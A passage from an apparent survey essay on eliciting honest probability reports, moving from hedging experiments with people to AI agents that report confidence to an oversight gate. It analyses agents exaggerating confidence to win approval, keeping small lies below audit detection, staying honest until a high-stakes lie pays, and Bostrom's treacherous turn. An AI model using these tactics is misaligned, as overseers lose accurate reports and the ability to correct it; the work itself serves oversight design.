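High pay distorted the reports most. With a slope of 0.29, reports rose by only about three points when the true probability rose by ten points near the middle of the range. Participants who knew the payments were imaginary came closest to the truth on average, though their answers were noisier and they more often put two events in the wrong order.

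The bonuses lowered reports, as the theory predicts for people who want more money in the state without the bonus. The effect was clear for likely events and hard to see for the least likely ones. It was also smaller than predicted. For risk-averse participants, the theory predicted a crossing point of 0.25 with the low stake and reports that were always below the true probability with the high stake. The results of the betting treatments also partly matched the theory. People bet more on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them, but they did not give the same report across a range of beliefs.

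Hedging cannot fully explain these data. When participants had to work out the chance that the two dice would add up to a number in a given range, the control slope fell from 0.74 to about 0.49, although the true probabilities and the payments were the same. The difficulty of the calculation would not affect an agent that maximizes expected utility. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treated the harder probabilities as ambiguous and disliked not being sure of the odds. The experiment is good evidence that stakes and pay affect people's reports, but weaker evidence that people follow the hedging formula.

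### How often people hedge

Laboratory experiments often create a stake by accident. Participants play a game for money, and the experimenter also pays them for predicting what the other players will do. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people use their predictions to hedge by comparing two payment schemes. One paid for both the game and the prediction, which allows hedging. The other paid for only one of them, chosen at random, so a good result in one could not make up for a bad result in the other.

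Blanco and colleagues first tested for hedging in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. A first mover who cooperates risks being exploited, and can insure against this by predicting that others will not cooperate. With 30 participants under each scheme, they found no sign of hedging, but the opportunity was hard to spot and the gain was small.

The next game made hedging both easy to see and worthwhile. Two players each chose A or B, and both earned a sum if their choices matched. Each could earn the same sum again by correctly guessing the other's choice. A player who chose A and guessed B was certain to win exactly one of the two payments. If a player's utility is the square root of the money won, this hedge is better unless the player is more than about 71 percent sure of the other's choice. A sizable share of players guessed the option they had not chosen themselves.

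In their written explanations, some participants said they had noticed the hedge but preferred to gamble on the larger total. Others said they expected their partners to hedge and chose their own moves accordingly, so the payment for predictions changed the game even for people who did not hedge.

The results suggest that hedging depends on whether people notice the opportunity. This offers a principal little reassurance, because a capable AI agent may be better than a student in a laboratory at finding such opportunities. Random payment will also not always be available, since the farmer's principal cannot randomly cancel a drought the way an experimenter can cancel the winnings from a game.

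### Paying in lottery tickets

If the principal does not know how the agent feels about risk, no score with fixed payments can be relied on to reveal the agent's probability. Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove this in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*. Their intuition is that the principal has two unknowns, the belief and the utility function, but only one observed outcome on which to base the payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, from November 2026, shows how little a score that works for every risk attitude could reveal when agents have exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−θw), where θ measures risk aversion. For reports short of certainty, a rule that is proper at every θ must either ignore the report or pay one fixed sum when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower fixed sum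 otherwise. The principal would learn at most which outcome the agent thinks more likely.

Paying in lottery tickets avoids this limit. The principal calculates a Brier score between 0 and 1, then draws a number at random from the same range. If the number is below the score, the agent wins a fixed prize, and otherwise it wins nothing. A report that earns 0.84 gives the agent an 84 percent chance of the prize. With only two possible results, a cautious agent has no middling payment to prefer, so it maximizes its chance of winning. If the agent maximizes expected utility and has no outside stake, its best report is its belief, whatever its attitude to risk.

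An outside stake brings the problem back. Let v1 be the value of the prize to the agent if the event happens and v0 its value if it does not. The best report now satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × v1/v0.

A prize of 100 would take the farmer from 200 to 300 in a wet year and from 100 to 200 in a dry one. In log utility, those gains are worth about 0.41 and 0.69. With a belief of 0.5, he therefore reports about 0.37, only slightly closer to his belief than the 1/3 he reported for a small score paid in money. A prize of 10,000 would raise his report to 0.46, and even a prize of a million would raise it only to 0.48.

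Armantier and Treich note that tickets do work if the agent's stake is also paid in tickets. An experimenter who sets the stake can arrange this, but a principal usually cannot when the stake arises elsewhere.

The evidence is mixed on whether tickets make people behave as if they were risk-neutral. Schlag and van der Weele cite a 1999 experiment that casts doubt on this and more recent work that supports it. More broadly, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) found that theoretically robust but complex methods do not systematically do better than simply asking people what they think.

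People may also value a prize for reasons unrelated to wealth. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli studied people's beliefs about themselves using the lottery procedure that Kadane and colleagues analysed. They estimate that participants overstated these beliefs by 18 percent to gain more control over their payment. Correcting for risk aversion would not remove that bias, because it comes from a preference for one way of winning over another.

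### Can the principal separate the belief from the stake?

A principal who knew the farmer's wealth and utility could infer from his report of 1/3 that he believed the chance of rain was 0.5. Without that knowledge, the principal couldn't distinguish him from a farmer who had no stake in the weather and believed the chance was 1/3, because that farmer would also report 1/3 if the bet were small enough.

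In *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*, Karni and Safra (1995) studied methods based on marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which someone will give up a little money in one state for a little more in another. They proved that these methods cannot recover beliefs without bias if the experimenter does not observe the stakes. According to Armantier and Treich, the result holds even if the experimenter knows the utility function and can run several experiments.

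The proof does not rule out methods that use other information. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) developed two kinds of procedure for a person whose wealth depends on the event in ways the experimenter cannot see.

One remedy relies on the agent's utility being bounded. Suppose it always lies between 0 and 1, and the principal offers lottery tickets that bring an enormous gain if they win and an enormous loss if they lose. If the gain raises the agent's utility to at least 0.99 and the loss lowers it to at most 0.01, whether or not the event occurs, then the difference between winning and losing is between 0.98 and 1 in both states. The agent's other wealth then hardly affects its report, and an agent with a belief of 0.5 would report between about 0.495 and 0.505. But the payments are so large that the principal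 must either bear an extremely high cost or make them hypothetical, as Tsakas (2022) observes in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. Hypothetical payments give the agent no incentive to answer truthfully.

Jaffray and Karni's other approach is to infer the person's wealth from their choices before eliciting the probability. A variation on the farmer example shows how this can work. If the principal first gives the farmer 100 units whatever the weather, his wealth becomes 300 or 200, and his report rises from 1/3 to 0.4. A farmer who really believes 1/3 and has no stake would not change his report, so the change reveals the stake.

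This test works for log utility but fails for the exponential utility in the November 2026 paper. The scores that the paper tailors to a known θ assume that the agent's outside wealth does not vary with the event. If an agent with this utility and θ = 0.01 gets an extra 100 units when it rains, an additional unit of money is worth only 0.37 times as much to it in the wet state as in the dry one. If it believes the probability of rain is 0.5, it reports 0.27 under the tailored score. A gift of 100 in both states leaves the report unchanged, because it reduces the value of further money by the same proportion in each. The agent's choices among payments that depend on the weather will always match those of an agent that believes 0.27 and has no stake, so the principal could know θ exactly and still not recover the belief.

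Tsakas considers a harder case, in which the agent cares about the event itself. A woman's husband is paralysed, and she believes he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. She is risk-neutral, but money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they can then enjoy it together. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplied by 81, the odds become 9 to 1, so under a quadratic score she reports 90 percent. Someone who believed 90 percent and valued money equally whether or not he recovered would rank every possible bet on his recovery as she does, so no payment that depends only on whether he recovers can distinguish the two.

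Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife about something other than her husband's health. Suppose he enters a drug trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of receiving a placebo, and she does not know which treatment he received. The principal asks her how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he does not. Once his health is settled, she no longer cares which treatment he had, so money is worth the same to her whichever it was, and an ordinary score works.

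Suppose she answers 12.5 percent and 75 percent. Let x be her overall probability that he recovers, now that he may have had the drug. Her answers must average out to the known 50 percent, so

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5,

which gives x = 0.4. The probability that he both recovers and had the placebo is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.1, which is her belief about his recovery without the drug.

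Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, compares this with instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The principal no longer has to assume that the wife is indifferent to her husband's recovery, only that she does not care about the treatment once she knows the result. But she must also update her beliefs consistently, and the method gives no protection if she wants to influence what somebody does with the answer. If she knew how the principal would combine her two replies, she could choose them to produce any probability she liked, though she would lose some of her score.

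### What would have to be true of an AI agent

An ordinary proper score elicits an AI agent's belief only if the agent values each unit of score equally, no matter how much it already has or which outcome occurs. This is true even when the report influences nothing. Reinforcement learning usually aims at the highest average reward, which might favour a risk-neutral agent. But the trained agent might not be risk-neutral, and a unit of score might not be equally useful to it after success and after failure.

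Suppose that, in the software update example, the principal pays the agent in computing time. If the update fails, the agent will need computing time to repair it, so each unit might be worth twice as much to the agent. An agent that believes the update has a 0.4 chance of working would then report 0.25. If instead the principal will retire the agent after a failure, the agent may place no value on a score received afterwards. It would then do best to report 1 for any update with some chance of working, because the penalty for overconfidence applies only after a failure.

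Multiplying the payments by a thousand would not change either report, because it raises the value of the score in both states by the same factor. Paying in lottery tickets would not help either, because the prize would still be worth more to the agent after one outcome than after the other. To correct the reports, the principal would need to know the ratio between those two values. In the retirement case even that would not be enough, because the agent gives the same report at every belief above zero. The principal would have to find a reward that the agent still valued after a failure.

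## Trading accuracy for influence over a decision

A developer can let an AI agent act on its own when its confidence is high and send other cases to a human reviewer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compare several ways of producing the confidence number for such a gate, including having the model state it. The small model they used stated only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and these scores separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. A more capable agent would probably give more informative numbers, but if it wants to act, it has a reason to state a number high enough to pass.

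Unlike the farmer's report, which had no effect on the weather, this agent's report determines what happens next. To rule out hedging, we assume from here on that the agent values every unit of score equally, whatever the outcome.

### The oversight model

Lovén and Tarkoma model the problem as a game. The principal first announces an approval rule q, where q(r) is the probability that it will approve an agent that reports r. The agent then forms its belief p that its plan will succeed, and reports r. The principal approves or refuses according to q. Once the outcome is known, the agent receives its score.

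Suppose the principal gains 6 units if an approved software update works, loses 4 if it fails, and gets nothing if it refuses the update. Approving an update that has a probability p of working is then worth 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.4. This is the principal's break-even probability. If the payoffs are u_s after a success, u_f after a failure and u_d after a refusal, it equals

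(u_d − u_f)/(u_s − u_f).

The agent wants approval whatever it believes, because approval is worth γ to it even for an update it expects to fail. The two sides therefore agree only about updates with beliefs above 0.4.

Lovén and Tarkoma let the principal control only the approval rule. The score is already fixed, for example by the agent's training, and the principal cannot charge the agent for approval. The agent is scored even when the principal refuses an update, so the principal must still find out whether that update would have worked, perhaps by having an engineer test it.

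### Why sorting and honesty conflict

If all agents reported honestly, the principal could approve every update for which the agent's belief is above 0.4 and refuse all the others. But an agent whose belief is just below an approval threshold loses almost no score by reporting the threshold instead, so some agents will always misreport.

Raising the chance of approval gradually does not avoid the conflict, because a small exaggeration is worthwhile wherever that chance rises with the report. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, for strictly proper scores with a smooth curve G, all agents report honestly only if every report has the same chance of approval, which means the principal cannot use the reports to decide approval.

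It could instead accept false reports that are easy to decode. If it approves with probability equal to the report r, every report below 1 under the Brier score exaggerates the agent's belief by the same amount, 0.045 when γ/β is 0.09. Subtracting that amount recovers the belief. But with this approval rule, it would approve an agent with a belief of 0.2 about a quarter of the time, and refuse an agent with a belief of 0.9 about one time in eighteen.

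### A bar that allows for the lie

The principal can still make the right decisions, because it can predict how far each agent will exaggerate. If it approved every report of at least 0.4, agents with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.4 would report 0.4 and be approved. If all beliefs in that range were equally common, the principal would lose an average of 1.5 units on each of these approvals. Lovén and Tarkoma propose raising the approval threshold, in this case to 0.7, so that only agents with beliefs of at least 0.4 are approved.

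| Belief | Score lost by reporting 0.7 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| 0.39 | 0.0961 | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 0.41 | 0.0841 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 | Approve |

Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 exaggerate to pass, as they did earlier with the same threshold, and all others report honestly. The principal therefore makes the same decisions it would make if it knew the agents' beliefs, even though every report of exactly 0.7 comes from an agent that believes 0.7 or less.

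Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve. It is the report r₀ at which an agent with the break-even belief would lose exactly as much score as approval is worth:

D(0.4, r₀) = γ/β.

Under the Brier score, this gives a reserve of r₀ = 0.4 + √(γ/β), which is 0.7 when γ/β = 0.09. Under the logarithmic score, the same ratio gives a reserve of about 0.61. A principal who kept the reserve at 0.7 under the logarithmic score would refuse agents with beliefs between 0.4 and about 0.5, because reporting 0.7 would lower their expected score by more than acceptance is worth to them.

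The principal does not need to know how common good and bad updates are, because r₀ depends only on the break-even probability, the score and the ratio γ/β. By contrast, a seller who sets a reserve price for an auction has to estimate what the buyers are likely to pay.

The bar can also be less abrupt. In the example, the principal could refuse every report below 0.55, approve every report of 0.7 or more, and raise the chance of approval in a straight line between the two. For each unit by which an agent with a belief just above 0.4 lowered its report from 0.7, it would gain slightly less than 0.6 units of score but lose approval worth 0.6 units, so it would stay at 0.7. If the line rose more gently, some agents with beliefs just above 0.4 would report less than 0.7, and the principal would sometimes refuse updates it should approve. This harm grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness,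 so it is small when the line is only slightly too gentle.

### Where a bounded score runs out

The approval threshold has to rise with the stake, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Under the Brier score, an agent with the break-even belief of 0.4 loses 0.36 units by reporting 1. The principal must therefore require a report of 1 when γ/β = 0.36, and no threshold is high enough at any higher ratio. If γ/β is 0.5, agents with beliefs above about 0.29 will report 1 to pass. If it is above 1, even an agent that is certain the update will fail will report 1.

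The limit under the Brier score is (1 − break-even probability)². It is therefore lowest for the decisions that call for the most caution.

| Break-even probability | Largest workable γ/β under the Brier score | Upper limit for any proper score between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The last column follows from the fact that, under any proper score, a higher report scores at least as well if the update works. An agent that reports 1 instead of its true belief can therefore lose score only if the update fails. If the score runs from 0 to 1, that loss is at most 1. An agent with a belief of 0.4 expects failure with probability 0.6, so it expects to lose at most 0.6. A better-designed score with the same range can raise the expected loss, but only up to that limit.

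Suppose an agent asks to run a command that will destroy a company's backups if it goes wrong, and the principal wants to approve only if the chance of success is above 0.99. Under the Brier score, no threshold on the agent's reported probability can enforce this if the agent values approval (γ) at more than one ten-thousandth of the score's full range (β). The principal can scale up the payments until β is 10,000 times γ, provided that it can afford them and the agent still values the extra payment. Otherwise it has to refuse every request, tolerate some bad approvals, or make approval worth less to the agent, for example by granting it only some of the time.

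Under the logarithmic score, a suitable bar exists for every finite stake, because the expected loss from reporting exactly 1 is infinite. The table below gives the bars for a break-even probability of 0.4. The two scores use different units, so the table shows only how each bar changes as the stake grows.

| γ/β | Bar under the Brier score | Bar under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
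| 0.36 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | None | 0.94 |
| 5 | None | 0.99992 |
| 10 | None | 0.99999998 |

When the bar is already close to 1, each extra unit of γ/β shrinks the remaining gap between the bar and 1 by about four fifths. At γ/β = 5, agents with beliefs of 0.41 and 0.999 both report 0.99992, so a reader can infer only that the belief is above 0.4.

The principal must also be able to collect the penalty. If an agent reports 0.99992 and the update fails, its logarithmic score is about −9.5. If the principal can take at most 5 units, it cannot accept reports above about 0.993, where the penalty for failure is exactly 5. An agent with a belief of 0.4 expects to lose only about 2.3 units by reporting 0.993, so no bar will work if its γ/β is above 2.3. A larger finite cap would raise this limit but not remove it.

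### What the false reports cost

When the bar works, false reports don't harm the principal as long as it uses them only to decide whether to approve. Other readers may lose a good deal. If all beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 are equally common, updates reported at exactly 0.7 fail 45 percent of the time, not the 30 percent that the report implies. An insurer who takes the report at face value and covers a loss of 1,000 on each failure will charge 300 for cover that costs 450 on average.

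Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score that an overseer has also used to approve an action. The overseer has allowed for the agent's exaggeration, but the clinician sees only the inflated number. Combining several reports does not remove the exaggeration. If ten agents each believe the probability is 0.5 but report 0.7 to pass the same threshold, their average is still 0.7.

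The principal may want more than a yes or a no. If it has approved ten updates but has time to install only three, it will want the three most likely to work. It cannot pick them out when all ten reports are 0.7.

No later correction can recover the lost information. Alves and Vermeersch make a related distinction about confidence scores. A developer can relabel a model's scores if they are all too high but still rank its answers correctly, but relabelling cannot separate good and bad answers that have the same score. The bar at 0.7 creates this second problem for all beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7, which the principal cannot tell apart.

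The rule also penalizes honesty. If an agent values honesty above everything else and believes 0.6, it reports 0.6. The principal then refuses approval, although approving would have been worth 2 units on average. The bar leads to the right decisions only when agents exaggerate as much as the principal expects.

### What the principal must know

To set the bar, the principal has to know the ratio γ/β. Suppose it assumes the ratio is 0.09 and sets the bar at 0.7. If the true ratio is 0.04, agents will exaggerate by at most 0.2, and the principal will refuse good updates when the agents' beliefs are between 0.4 and 0.5. If the true ratio is 0.16, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and the principal will approve bad updates when their beliefs are as low as 0.3. If the principal can't tell the two kinds of agents apart, any single bar will produce mistakes when it faces both.

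Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the ratio comes from the agent's training and that the bar is only as accurate as the principal's estimate of the ratio. They suggest that developers could lower the ratio by rewarding accuracy more or approval less. At a ratio of 0.0009, for example, the bar would be 0.43, and few agents would need to exaggerate. This works only if the trained agent values accuracy and approval in the proportions its developers rewarded.

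The principal might be able to estimate the ratio γ/β from the reports themselves. With a bar at 0.7, agents report honestly when their confidence is too far below the bar for exaggeration to be worthwhile. Over many updates, the reports should therefore show a gap between some lower level and 0.7. If the gap starts at 0.5, the largest exaggeration is 0.2, so γ/β is 0.04 and the bar should be 0.6. But an agent that knows its reports will be used to adjust the bar has a new reason to distort them.

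The principal can also check the agent's reports against outcomes, but this is slow. Suppose an agent reports 0.7 for a long series of updates that each have a 0.7 − Δ chance of working. After n updates, the share that worked will be close to 0.7 − Δ, with a typical random error of about 0.46/√n. The exaggeration Δ is twice this error when n is about 0.84/Δ². The principal therefore needs about 84 outcomes to notice an exaggeration of 0.1, about 8,400 for one of 0.01, and about 840,000 for one of 0.001. Lovén and Tarkoma cite results showing that no test based on outcomes can avoid this growth in n.

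Small exaggerations can also benefit the agent most. Each exaggeration of size Δ worsens its Brier score by Δ², and by the time the principal notices, these losses add up to about 0.84, whatever the size of Δ. If the agent gains γΔ from each one, as when its report sets its share of a budget, its total gain by then is about 0.84γ/Δ. An agent that exaggerates by 0.01 therefore gains ten times as much before detection as one that exaggerates by 0.1.

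The bar at 0.7 leads to larger lies, which are easier to notice. If all beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 are equally common, about forty outcomes would show that updates reported at exactly 0.7 work less than 70% of the time. An unusual number of reports would also be exactly 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that a principal that collected reports from many agents could detect this cluster if it knew how honest reports would be distributed. An agent could make the cluster less obvious by sometimes reporting 0.72, with little further loss in score.

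A clear gap between an agent's reports and the outcomes does not prove that the agent lied, since an honest agent with poor judgement would leave the same record. An auditor might therefore tolerate small errors, which the agent can exploit. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a forecaster should use a small allowance of calibration error to influence someone else's decision. If the forecaster's payoff does not depend on the event itself and the error is measured by a standard metric, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report middling ones accurately.

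### Readers who expect exaggeration

The principal in the oversight model announces its rule in advance and keeps to it, but many readers of forecasts make no such commitment and act on what they think a forecast means. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants a reader to believe that some quantity is higher than it is, and who faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria he analyses, almost every sender exaggerates, and the reader expects this and discounts what it hears. The sender incurs the penalty without systematically misleading the reader, but it keeps exaggerating because the reader would discount an honest statement too.

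Kartik's example is stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate. If clients assume that every rating is one grade too generous, they will take an analyst's honest "hold" to mean "sell."

A maximum on the quantity also limits exaggeration. Senders near the maximum cannot exaggerate enough to distinguish themselves from those with slightly lower values, so some of them send the same message. Kartik finds that this happens however large the penalty for lying is, although a larger penalty reduces the exaggeration. The Brier score has a similar limit when an agent's stake requires a bar above 1.

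In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) consider an online platform that makes claims about products to a customer who cannot see how it arrives at those claims. The platform wants to make a sale every time. It incurs a penalty for miscalibration, which depends on the gap between the probability it claims for a group of products and the share of them that turn out to be good.

In one example, a quarter of the products are good. The customer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so buying is worthwhile only if the product has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. Without a penalty, the platform would say whatever sells best about every product, so the customer would believe none of it and never buy. With a penalty, the platform can accurately say "50 percent" about a group made up of all the good products and a third of the bad ones, and "0 percent" about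 the rest.

The platform then has an incentive to move more bad products into the first group. Let λ be the penalty for each unit of gap between the claimed probability and the true share. If the customer always bought, each product moved would add one sale and a penalty of λ/2. If λ is at least 2, the penalty is enough to deter the platform, and the customer can safely buy whenever the platform says "50 percent". If λ is 1, the customer must buy only half the time, so that the platform's average gain from moving a product is no more than the penalty.

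With more than two kinds of product, a weak penalty also pushes the platform towards more extreme claims. The further apart its claims are, the larger the penalty for moving a product from one group to another, so the customer has more reason to believe them. Guo and Shmaya cite Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires, among other things, that the host cancel less than 1 percent of bookings. If a guest's host cancels and the guest hears of another recent cancellation, the guest has good reason to doubt the label.

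For the measures of miscalibration used in these examples, a stronger penalty never hurts the platform and may help it, because customers have more reason to believe what it says. A stronger penalty does not necessarily help the customer. In the example with λ at 2 or above, half of the products the customer buys are bad, so on average the customer does no better than by never buying.

A penalty for statistical miscalibration protects a principal less than a proper score does. Suppose that, out of every eight updates, an agent gives three a 0.9 chance of working and five a 0.1 chance, but reports 0.4 for all of them. If its beliefs are accurate, 40 percent of the updates will work, so its record will be perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier score, it would lose an average of 0.15 units per report compared with reporting its actual beliefs. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) makes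 the same point about tests of a forecaster's record, which vague forecasts can pass just as truthful ones can.

If the penalty is smooth, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence is, the platform will not keep even its "50 percent" claims accurate, because adding a few more bad products to the group barely raises the penalty at first. Guo and Shmaya describe an equilibrium in which the platform has to exaggerate to be believed. With λ = 1, it claims a probability of about 0.82 for a group of products of which half are good. The customer buys only after that claim and knows that it means 0.5. The claim works like a report of 0.7 in the oversight model, except that the threshold comes from the customer's expectations instead of an announced rule.

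Guo and Shmaya also checked a real claim of this kind. The property website Redfin labelled some houses "hot homes", meaning they had at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 of these homes in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018, and found that 53.1 percent got an accepted offer in that time. About thirty homes would normally be enough to detect a gap that large, so chance cannot explain it. They take it as an example of the exaggeration their model predicts, but a poor algorithm could have produced the same figures.

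## Honest reports kept up until one of them matters

In the oversight model, the agent reports once, about one plan. In practice it may report on hundreds, and a principal who catches it lying about one software update may ignore what it says about the rest. An agent that wants to influence later decisions therefore has a reason for honesty that does not depend on the score. Guo and Shmaya included such a reason in their platform's payoff, as a penalty whose size they assume. One can also derive the size from how much the agent values the principal's future trust.

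### What a lie costs in trust

Let the principal's trust be worth w to the agent in every round. The agent multiplies any benefit by a discount factor δ, a number below 1, for each round it has to wait. If a single lie ends the principal's trust for good, the agent that lies today gives up

w(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = wδ/(1 − δ).

It therefore stays honest as long as

γ ≤ βD(p, r) + wδ/(1 − δ),

where γ is what it gains from the lie and βD(p, r) is the expected score it loses. With w = 1 and δ = 0.9, the trust is worth 9. In the software update example, an agent that believes 0.4 and reports 0.7 also loses 0.09 units of Brier score if β is 1, so it lies only if approval is worth more than 9.09. With the score alone to restrain it, it lied for anything above 0.09.

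Nearly all the restraint in this example comes from the agent's patience. At a discount factor δ of 0.99, the trust is worth 99, and at 0.5 it is worth 1. The factor can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues. An agent that values the future as much as the present, but expects a one in ten chance each round that its developer will replace it, behaves as though δ were 0.9. For any δ below 1, the value of trust is finite, so a large enough stake outweighs it, just as it would outweigh a bounded score.

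The figure of 9 also assumes that the principal always discovers the lie, but a false probability is hard to detect. If a lie has only a 10 percent chance of ending the principal's trust, and honesty never ends it, the agent's expected loss from lying is 0.9 rather than 9.

A stricter principal could drop the agent after any approved update that fails. An agent that lies about an update with a 0.4 chance of working would then lose its position with probability 0.6. But if each of its later updates has a 0.8 chance of working, the agent can expect to lose the principal's trust fairly soon even if it never lies again, so that trust is worth only about 3.2 to it today. The expected loss from lying is then 0.6 × 3.2, or about 1.9. The strict rule makes punishment more likely, but it also reduces the value of the trust the agent would lose.

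### Why the lie waits

This rule compares lying now with never lying. An agent that plans ahead can also stay honest now and lie later, when it has more to gain.

Say a lie today would gain the agent 20, and it knows that a decision worth 50 to it will come up in k rounds. If it waits, it enjoys k more rounds of trust and then takes the 50, which is worth

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ + 50δᵏ

today. For a decision five rounds away this comes to about 33, and for one twelve rounds away to 20.6. Only at thirteen rounds does it fall below 20. (The lost score is too small to change the comparison.) So the agent passes up a lie worth more than twice the 9.09 that seemed to be its price, because a better one is coming. Somebody watching it turn down the 20 could easily conclude that it valued honesty for its own sake.

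If every round offered the same gain of 20, waiting one round would be worth 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, so the agent would lie at once. It delays lying only when the stakes vary or grow.

Being trusted is also worth less to an agent that knows how many rounds are left, so smaller gains become enough to tempt it to misreport.

| Rounds still to come | Value of future trust | Gain needed for a lie to beat lasting honesty |
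|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9 | 9.09 |
| 20 | 7.91 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 5.95 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| None | 0 | 0.09 |

In the last round only the score restrains the agent, exactly as in the one-off case.

A principal who is certain that the agent will lie in the last round has good reason to ignore the last report. But then the agent gains nothing by keeping the principal's trust for that round, so only the score gives it a reason to be honest in the round before, and the principal should ignore that report too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Trust can survive if nobody knows which round will be the last, or if the principal is unsure what the agent wants.

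### Sobel's adviser

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Promises don't help the listener tell them apart, so an adviser becomes credible only by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. As *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) summarizes the result, the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies the idea to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend until someone exploits the resulting trust.

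The listener is not being foolish. Take a listener who thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and who expects an enemy to tell the truth 60 percent of the time at this stage. After one true report, the probability of a friend rises to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625,

and after five true reports it is about 0.93. If the listener expected enemies to tell the truth every time for now, the same five reports would leave the probability at 0.5. A true report builds trust only to the extent that an enemy might have lied instead.

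While the enemy is building trust with honest reports, the listener also gets good advice. Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

Sobel assumes that a friend always tells the truth. Morris drops that assumption and finds that concern for reputation can lead a friend to mislead the listener too. In Morris's two-period game, a biased adviser always wants the listener to take a higher action, such as spending more on a policy. Recommending more therefore makes any adviser look biased, even if the recommendation turns out to be right. A friend who has evidence for spending more may hide it today to have influence tomorrow. If friends care enough about tomorrow, their advice carries no information. An honest AI agent could face the same pressure. If principals come to associate high reports with agents that always want approval, an honest agent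 whose estimate is 0.8 and who hopes to be useful next year has a reason to report 0.6.

A principal can limit the damage by keeping early decisions small. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study a case where the receiver of the advice has the hidden bias. A manufacturer tells a retailer what it knows about demand, and the retailer sets the price. A retailer that follows its own bias reveals it and gets no useful information again. If the possible bias is large, both sides do best when the stakes grow by a constant factor from each decision to the next, because a biased retailer behaves well only while a bigger decision is still to come. With a bias of 1 in their units, each decision matters four times as much as the one before, and over ten rounds about three quarters of the total stakes fall on the last. A biased retailer may reveal itself earlier,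 since it sometimes follows its bias, but one that reaches the last round is certain to follow it.

Developers who start an AI agent on small jobs and give it larger ones as it proves itself are following a similar schedule. This exposes careless and impatient agents while the jobs are still small, but it gives a patient agent that understands the schedule a reason to stay honest until the jobs are larger.

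### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about AI, which he called the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system whose goals its developers would reject cooperates while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues its goals openly. Bostrom was warning developers who hoped to confine a system and release it once it had behaved well for long enough.

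Sobel's enemy loses its influence when it lies, so it picks a moment when the lie is worth that loss. After a treacherous turn, the AI system is powerful enough that it no longer needs anyone's trust, so wδ/(1 − δ) in the rule above falls to zero even if more rounds remain. Offering it a longer or more valuable relationship would not help, since it can take what the relationship would have given it.

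Sobel's listener knows that the adviser may be an enemy and discounts the advice accordingly. But Bostrom's developers take good behaviour as evidence of good goals, and that evidence seems to get stronger as the system becomes more capable, because a more capable system is better at working out what the developers hope to see.

Sobel's enemy knows from the start that it is an enemy, but an agent can also turn without having planned to. Bostrom describes a system that wants to please its sponsor and at first does so by doing good work. Later it becomes able to please him by interfering with his brain. Its early record contained no lies, but was no guide to what it would do with more power.

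Sobel's result follows from the rules of a defined game, while the treacherous turn is a prediction about systems that did not exist in 2014. That prediction depends on whether training gives an AI system lasting goals, which is a separate question.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI agent that reports its chance of success. A user has two tasks to do in sequence, each worth 1 to her when done. In the paper's experiment, doing a task herself costs her 0.50 and always works, or she can pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it. Delegating is better if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60.

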